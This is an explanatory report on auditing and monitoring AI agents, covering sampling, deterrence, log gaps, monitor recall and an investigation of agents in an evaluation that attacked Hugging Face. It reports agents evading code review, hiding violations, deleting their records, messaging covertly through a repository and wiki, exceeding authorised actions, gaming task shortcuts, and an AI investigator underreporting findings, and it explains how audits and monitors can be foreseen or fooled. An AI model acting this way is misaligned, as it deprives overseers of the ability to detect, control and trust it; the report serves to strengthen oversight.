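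The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions are in the collection. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user had set explicit code review rules that the agents could break. Zhang notes that many other sessions required no review, so the agents had none to evade. An organisation that samples its own traffic should therefore limit how many sessions it takes from any one user, or at least report how many users account for the cases it finds.

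### When rare audits deter

Random reviews could also deter misconduct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing at random as well as after alerts, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this idea with an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the violation. The company that provides the agent chooses how often to audit and how large the penalty is. An agent's penalty can be a low score in training, so the company can make it far larger than any fine a person could pay. In simplified form, audits deter a violation when

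audit probability ≥ gain ÷ (detection × penalty)

Gain is what the agent gets from the violation, minus what it loses by concealing it. Detection is the chance that an audit still finds the evidence. If the gain is 10 points, detection is 50% and the penalty is 1,000 points, auditing 2% of sessions is enough to offset the gain. With a penalty of 100,000 points, auditing 0.02% is enough. In the example month, 500 random reviews cover 0.05% of sessions, so with 50% detection the penalty would have to be 4,000 times the gain.

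Rare audits deter every type of agent in this model only under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation has to survive the agent's attempts to hide it. If the agent can cheaply reduce detection to zero, no penalty or audit rate is high enough.
- The penalty has to be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can gain 10 points and lose only those 10, trying is never worse than giving up.
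- The agent must not be able to find out in advance whether it will face an audit. Otherwise it can violate the rules only when nobody will check, and a larger penalty makes no difference.

The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose, for example, that an agent gains 10 points from a violation and loses 2 by finding out whether its session will be audited. Finding out is worthwhile unless audits cover at least 80% of sessions, however large the penalty. An organisation can avoid this problem by drawing its sample after the sessions have ended.

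More auditing can also reduce the share of violators that get caught, because it deters some agents but gives those that continue more reason to hide what they do. Suppose an organisation doubles its audit rate from 1% to 2%, and better concealment cuts the chance that an audit detects a violation from 80% to 30%. The share of violators caught then drops from 0.8% to 0.6%. Finding fewer violations therefore does not prove that misconduct has become rarer.

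Gans and Holden apply the model to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on their methods and kept attacking other systems to try to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them at most the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so stopping would also have earned them nothing. Evidence of the main violation survived. According to their analysis, the failures were in the size of the penalty and the timing of the audit decision. One remedy is to give agents some credit for stopping when they can't find a permitted solution.

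The model has not been tested in experiments, and it assumes that agents weigh gains against penalties. Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty does not necessarily change how an agent ranks its options. In Zhang's sessions, severe monitor evasion often came from overeagerness, with agents reasoning that a change was too small to need the full process. Training with large penalties might change that habit, but telling such an agent about random audits may do little. People who use agents for fraud are a more conventional target for deterrence because they can lose their accounts.

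### Records that survive

An audit can find only what the records contain. An organisation should therefore store transcripts where agents can't edit or delete them, and keep them at least until it has drawn and reviewed its sample. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adds that protection against editing isn't enough, because cryptographic methods can prove that nobody changed a log entry after it was written, but an entry that was never written leaves no gap. Ordinary faults lose records, and the paper also cites agents that deleted records of their own actions, sometimes without being asked, when doing so raised their reward.

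Sampling can't find actions that no log recorded, but reviewers can estimate their number from the overlap between incomplete logs. Suppose one log contains 900 actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log contains 80% of the actions in the first (720 of 900). If the logs lose records independently, it should also contain about 80% of all actions, so the total is about 1,000. Together the logs contain 980, which leaves about 20 that neither recorded. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if an agent keeps the same actions out of both logs, because the logs will still overlap heavily.

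### Dividing the month's reviews

Alerts should come first. Together with the other uses recommended so far, they leave room for about 109 sampled sessions a month (the table assumes, as before, that reviewers recognise 90% of harmful sessions):

| Use | Reviews | Harmful sessions found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 160 | 54 |
| Second readings of alerts closed as harmless | 106 | 3 |
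| Planted test cases | 25 | None |
| Groups that stand out in an overview | 100 | Unknown |
| Random draws from just below the threshold | 79 | 0.3 |
| Random draws from all other sessions | 30 | 0.0005 |

At the earlier figures of $20 per review and $4,000 of averted damage, reviewing a near-threshold session with a 0.4% chance of harm costs $20 and averts an expected $16 of damage. If the scores in that range are poor at separating harmful sessions from harmless ones, drawing sessions at random finds about as many harmful ones as reading down the list. Random draws also provide an estimate of the rate of harm in the whole group. If that estimate stays high for several months, the organisation should lower its threshold.

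The 30 purely random draws are worth about eight cents each by the same calculation. They are meant to catch a large failure of the monitor. If it overlooked a behaviour that occurred in 2% of sessions, three months of these draws would have an 84% chance of including a case. If only 20 harmful sessions a month are hidden in this group, reviewers should find one about once in 140 years. Finding one in the first year would therefore be strong evidence that the monitor misses far more than 40 sessions a month, and the organisation should immediately search for others like it.

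## Monitoring systems in use and how much harm they catch

The review plan for the example month finds about 57 of the 100 harmful sessions. That figure assumes that the organisation records every session, that reviewers open every alert while a review can still help, and that somebody acts on each verdict. A fuller estimate extends the earlier product of three rates to five:

share of harm caught = coverage × recall × reached in time × recognised × acted on

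Each rate counts only the harmful sessions that made it through the step before. Suppose an organisation records 95% of harmful sessions, the monitor flags 60% of those, and reviewers open 90% of the flagged ones in time. They recognise the harm in 70% of the sessions they open, and somebody acts on 95% of their verdicts:

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34

The organisation catches about a third of the harm, although all five rates are at least 60%. The table shows how much it would gain by improving only one step.

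| Step | Rate now | Harm caught if failures at this step halve | Harm caught if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Recall | 60% | 45.5% | 56.9% |
| Reached in time | 90% | 36.0% | 37.9% |
| Recognised | 70% | 41.4% | 48.7% |
| Acted on | 95% | 35.0% | 35.9% |

An extra percentage point always helps most at the step with the lowest rate, which here is recall, but recall may not be the easiest rate to raise. A better monitor can take months to build, while writing a rule about who may stop an agent takes almost no effort.

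Improving one rate can also lower another. If the organisation raises recall to 80% by lowering the alert threshold, the queue grows, and reviewers might then reach only 70% of harmful sessions in time. The share caught would rise only from 34% to 35%. If the extra false alerts also cut recognition from 70% to 65%, the share caught would fall to 33%.

### One figure for several kinds of harm

Suppose half of the harmful sessions are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor flags 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones, so its recall is still 60%. Reviewers recognise 90% of the blatant cases they open and 50% of the subtle ones. An organisation that planted equal numbers of each in the review queue would measure a recognition rate of 70%. But three quarters of the harmful sessions the monitor flags are blatant, so reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful sessions that reach them.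 With the other rates unchanged, the share of harmful sessions caught is 39%.

The organisation catches 66% of blatant harm but only 12% of subtle harm, which that average hides. It is better to calculate the product separately for each kind of harm, even if some of the rates are guesses.

Harm is sometimes easier to catch when an agent repeats it. If an agent does the same harmful thing in five sessions, and each has an independent 34% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 88%. But if the monitor never receives that type of session, all five go unnoticed.

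### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session in full, including the agent's reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues a plan of its own.

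Reviewing these alerts would take less than half of one full-time job, since a thousand in five months is about seven a day, or 67 hours a month at 20 minutes each. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised at most 50 moderate alerts per million sessions, compared with 160 at the high threshold in the example month. Reviewers could therefore have reached a high share of alerts in time, although the 30 minutes covers only the time until a case goes to a reviewer, not until a verdict.

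The number of alerts is weak evidence of a monitor's recall. If one session in 10,000 was harmful, 20 million sessions would include 2,000 harmful ones, and 1,000 alerts could have caught at most half of them. If only one in a million was harmful, there would be 20, and the monitor might have caught them all.

The lack of top-level alerts is similarly hard to interpret. If the monitor flagged no sessions at that level, then by the rule of three the true number could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by the monitor's recall. That is six sessions if recall is 50% and 30 if it is 10%. Recall could be lowest for this category, because an agent with a secret plan would have a reason to avoid the monitor.

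*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the system for METR as it stood up to July 21, 2026. According to the resulting estimates, reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), 99.2% of internal traffic from OpenAI's Codex coding agent was eligible for monitoring, as was roughly 75% to 94% of one other class of internal agent traffic. In the worked example, lowering coverage from 95% to 75% would reduce the share of harm caught from 34% to 27%.

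### Why matching every employee report does not establish recall

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is good evidence that the monitor catches more than employees do. It doesn't measure the monitor's recall, because the sessions employees happen to notice and report are not a random sample of harmful ones.

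An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Of 1,000 harmful sessions, 100 are blatant and 900 are quiet. The monitor catches all 100 blatant ones and 90 of the quiet ones. Employees report 20 sessions, all of them blatant. The monitor has caught every session that employees reported, but its recall is 19%.

The capture-recapture method described earlier would give wrong estimates here too, because sessions that are obvious to a person tend to be obvious to a language model as well.

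Even for blatant incidents, matching every report is weak evidence if there were few reports. A monitor that matched 20 out of 20 could still miss about 14% of incidents like those. A better test would combine planted attacks that vary in how obvious they are with random samples of sessions that raised no alert.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI says in its technical report on the July 2026 attack that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. The monitor had effectively zero coverage of the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack, so its recall made no difference.

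Other tools did raise alerts. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool reported unusual network scanning. Staff traced it to agents that were using a software repository as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. Staff had seen the alert in time and largely worked out what was happening, but the process failed when the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

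A second alert followed on July 5, after the agents' activity had taken the repository offline. This time staff shut the repository down and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the attack began within days. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on July 19, six days after the main intrusion had ended.

OpenAI's later changes affect three of the five rates:

| Step | Change |
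|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitoring of agents' reasoning now extends to training and evaluations, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools |
| Reached in time | The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour |
| Acted on | If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity |

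The pause rule is probably the most useful of these for an incident like the one in June. Staff previously needed a reason to stop an evaluation, but now they need one to let it continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. However, staff will have to stop some harmless experiments when they can't quickly disprove a false alert, and those who see this happen often may become less careful about what they accept as proof that an alert is false.

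OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a test of one incident whose details the company already knew. The page also might not have changed the outcome, given what happened to the alert on June 27.

### How three people investigated 1,300 transcripts

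After an incident, investigators need to establish what happened across many sessions. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for the investigation. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need almost 100 working years to read them all.

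The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed large teams of other agents. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits provided by OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, or 15 times the cost of the $20 review in the earlier examples. An organisation could justify this spending for a serious incident, but not for routine monitoring.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the session in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The investigators found the sessions for only three of these, and a more detailed search by OpenAI later found six, so most of the relevant activity was missing.

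OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators repeated the check. An AI agent traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact steps that produced them, and probably identified the right author for six more. Any organisation with two records of the same activity can measure coverage this way. In this case the result changed the investigation, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after the third visit.

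With the larger set, they ran twelve searches, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents without benefiting themselves. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every part of every transcript, listed the most relevant steps, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. One search looked for agents that tried to warn a person. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

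This process resembles a triage queue, and it was also limited by reviewers' time. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

### Errors by the AI helpers and how people checked them

Besides the errors described earlier, one helper reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up but also found some real conflicts between agents. The search for communication outside the main message board missed a channel that a search for something else found.

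The investigators read many messages themselves, along with transcript excerpts, most of them chosen by helpers and some at random. These spot checks were difficult because short excerpts made little sense without a lot of context. METR expects that errors remain, and believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found.

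Checks worked better on tasks with a known answer. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the helpers wrote software to estimate the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the software, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared them with the estimates. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

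Even this test favoured the software, because known times tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones had another known time close by. Where known times were sparse, one estimate was about nine hours off.

More worryingly, the helpers may have misled the investigators on purpose. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them. Having another developer's model repeat a few of the most important searches would be a sensible precaution.

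### Can models reproduce a human investigation?

MessageBoardAuditBench tests how well AI investigators work without human help. It uses a different incident, which the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had already investigated. According to Fortune (2026), the collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as a private message board for about two months.

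The benchmark gives a model the wiki's logs without the researchers' annotations and asks it to work out what happened and why. The model has up to two hours to write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words. The benchmark's developers took 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that nobody could have discovered from the logs. Another model checks how many of the remaining 38 appear in the model's report. This count makes up 70% of the score, and the quality of the summary makes up the other 30%.

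Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although some of its runs switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR used, scored 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored only 38.4%. When the developers let models write 5,000 words, Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, the largest gain of any model tested. Astra had apparently found more than it reported, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to show people where to look.

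A score of 51.5% does not mean that the model found half of the facts. The scoring gives no credit for findings that the grader considers half covered, which lowers scores, or for true discoveries that the human researchers missed. The human report was also much longer than the models' reports.

In another respect, the test is easier than a real investigation because the models received a fixed set of logs. They never had to notice that data was missing and ask for more, as METR's investigators did. The results support using models to find leads and draft timelines, but not closing an investigation because a model's report contains no other findings.

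### What counts as the truth when reviewers disagree

Recall, precision and recognition all require somebody to decide which sessions were really harmful. Reviewers often disagree about that, and so do models.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine learning tasks that each contained an optional shortcut. Agents that took it scored better on the public test but did badly on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 runs involved cheating, and agreed on 93.6% of them.

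The models agreed with people less often than with each other. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 human labels without showing the annotators the models' verdicts, then excluded unclear cases, which left 25. Each model matched the human label in 19 of the 25. The two models gave the same verdict in 23 cases, but it differed from the human label in five of them.

Prasad and colleagues chose difficult cases, especially ones on which the models had disagreed, so the 76% match is not an estimate of the models' overall accuracy. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Hard cases help show where the instructions are vague. In one of the three tasks, for example, the data contained no real pattern, so any lasting gain had to come from luck or cheating. One judge classified 11.7% of those runs as cheating and the other 21.0%, because they differed on how much of a gain could be luck.

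The judges agreed on 86.4% of the runs in that task, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both called most runs honest. Chance agreement rises as harm gets rarer. Two reviewers who each mark 1% of sessions as harmful at random will agree on 98% of all sessions. Agreement on harmless sessions is therefore very weak evidence of quality. A better measure is how often a second reviewer confirms the sessions that the first called harmful.

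Facts about consequences can settle some disputes. The hidden test in *BAITBENCH* shows whether an improvement was real, and server records can show whether a customer file left the company. Other disputes require judgement, such as whether a vague instruction gave permission. A panel can apply written rules to these and record the cases it cannot settle.

The organisation should then report its results under more than one definition of harm. Suppose two reviewers both call 40 sessions harmful and disagree about another 20. A monitor flags 38 of the 40 and 8 of the 20. Its recall is 95% if a session counts as harmful only when both reviewers say so, and 77% if one reviewer is enough. Both figures are correct, but a manager shown only the first will have a much higher opinion of the monitor than one shown only the second.

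### What a trial of two interfaces would need

The small interface studies described earlier could not show whether people find more errors with one screen than with another. A trial that could show this would have to resemble real review work and still include enough harmful cases for researchers to count.

A study comparing triage interfaces needs both planted cases, for which the researchers know the right answer, and natural ones, because planted cases have the limits described earlier. A panel has to decide what happened in the natural cases. It should work from the full records, without knowing which interface each reviewer used. It should also check a sample of the sessions that reviewers called harmless, because otherwise a harmful session that everyone missed would count as a correct verdict.

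The number of harmful cases depends on the size of the improvement that the trial should detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in recognition from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each interface needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

harmful cases. An improvement from 70% to 80% requires about 290 per interface, or 580 in total. An improvement from 70% to 90% requires only about 59 per interface.

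These numbers are hard to reach when harmful sessions are as rare as they are in practice. At the high threshold in the example month, reviewers see 60 harmful sessions a month, so collecting 580 would take nearly ten months, or about seven with 25 planted cases added each month. Reviewers who pick alerts at random from the low threshold's queue see about 4.5 harmful sessions a month and would need more than ten years. Planting enough cases to make harm common would shorten the trial, but people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the trial might hide the misses that a better interface should prevent. A reasonable compromise is to plant enough cases that about 5% of reviews involve harm, then run a smaller group at the natural rate to see whether the results are similar. Several organisations could also pool their cases.

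The participants should be people who review agents for a living, working with their usual workload and time limits. Each should use both interfaces on different cases, so that a few unusually good reviewers don't make one interface look better. Software should assign the cases at random. Reviewers need time to get used to each interface before data collection starts, and the trial should run long enough for the novelty to wear off.

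Finally, the trial should measure speed and false alarms as well as recognition, because an interface can affect several of the five rates at once. Suppose reviewers take 20 minutes per session and recognise 70% of the harmful sessions they open with the old screen, but take 15 minutes and recognise 66% with the new one. At the high threshold, they already reach every alert, so they would recognise about 40 harmful sessions with the new screen instead of 42. At the low threshold, with alerts in random order, they could open 667 alerts instead of 500 and would recognise about 3.9 harmful sessions instead of 3.1.
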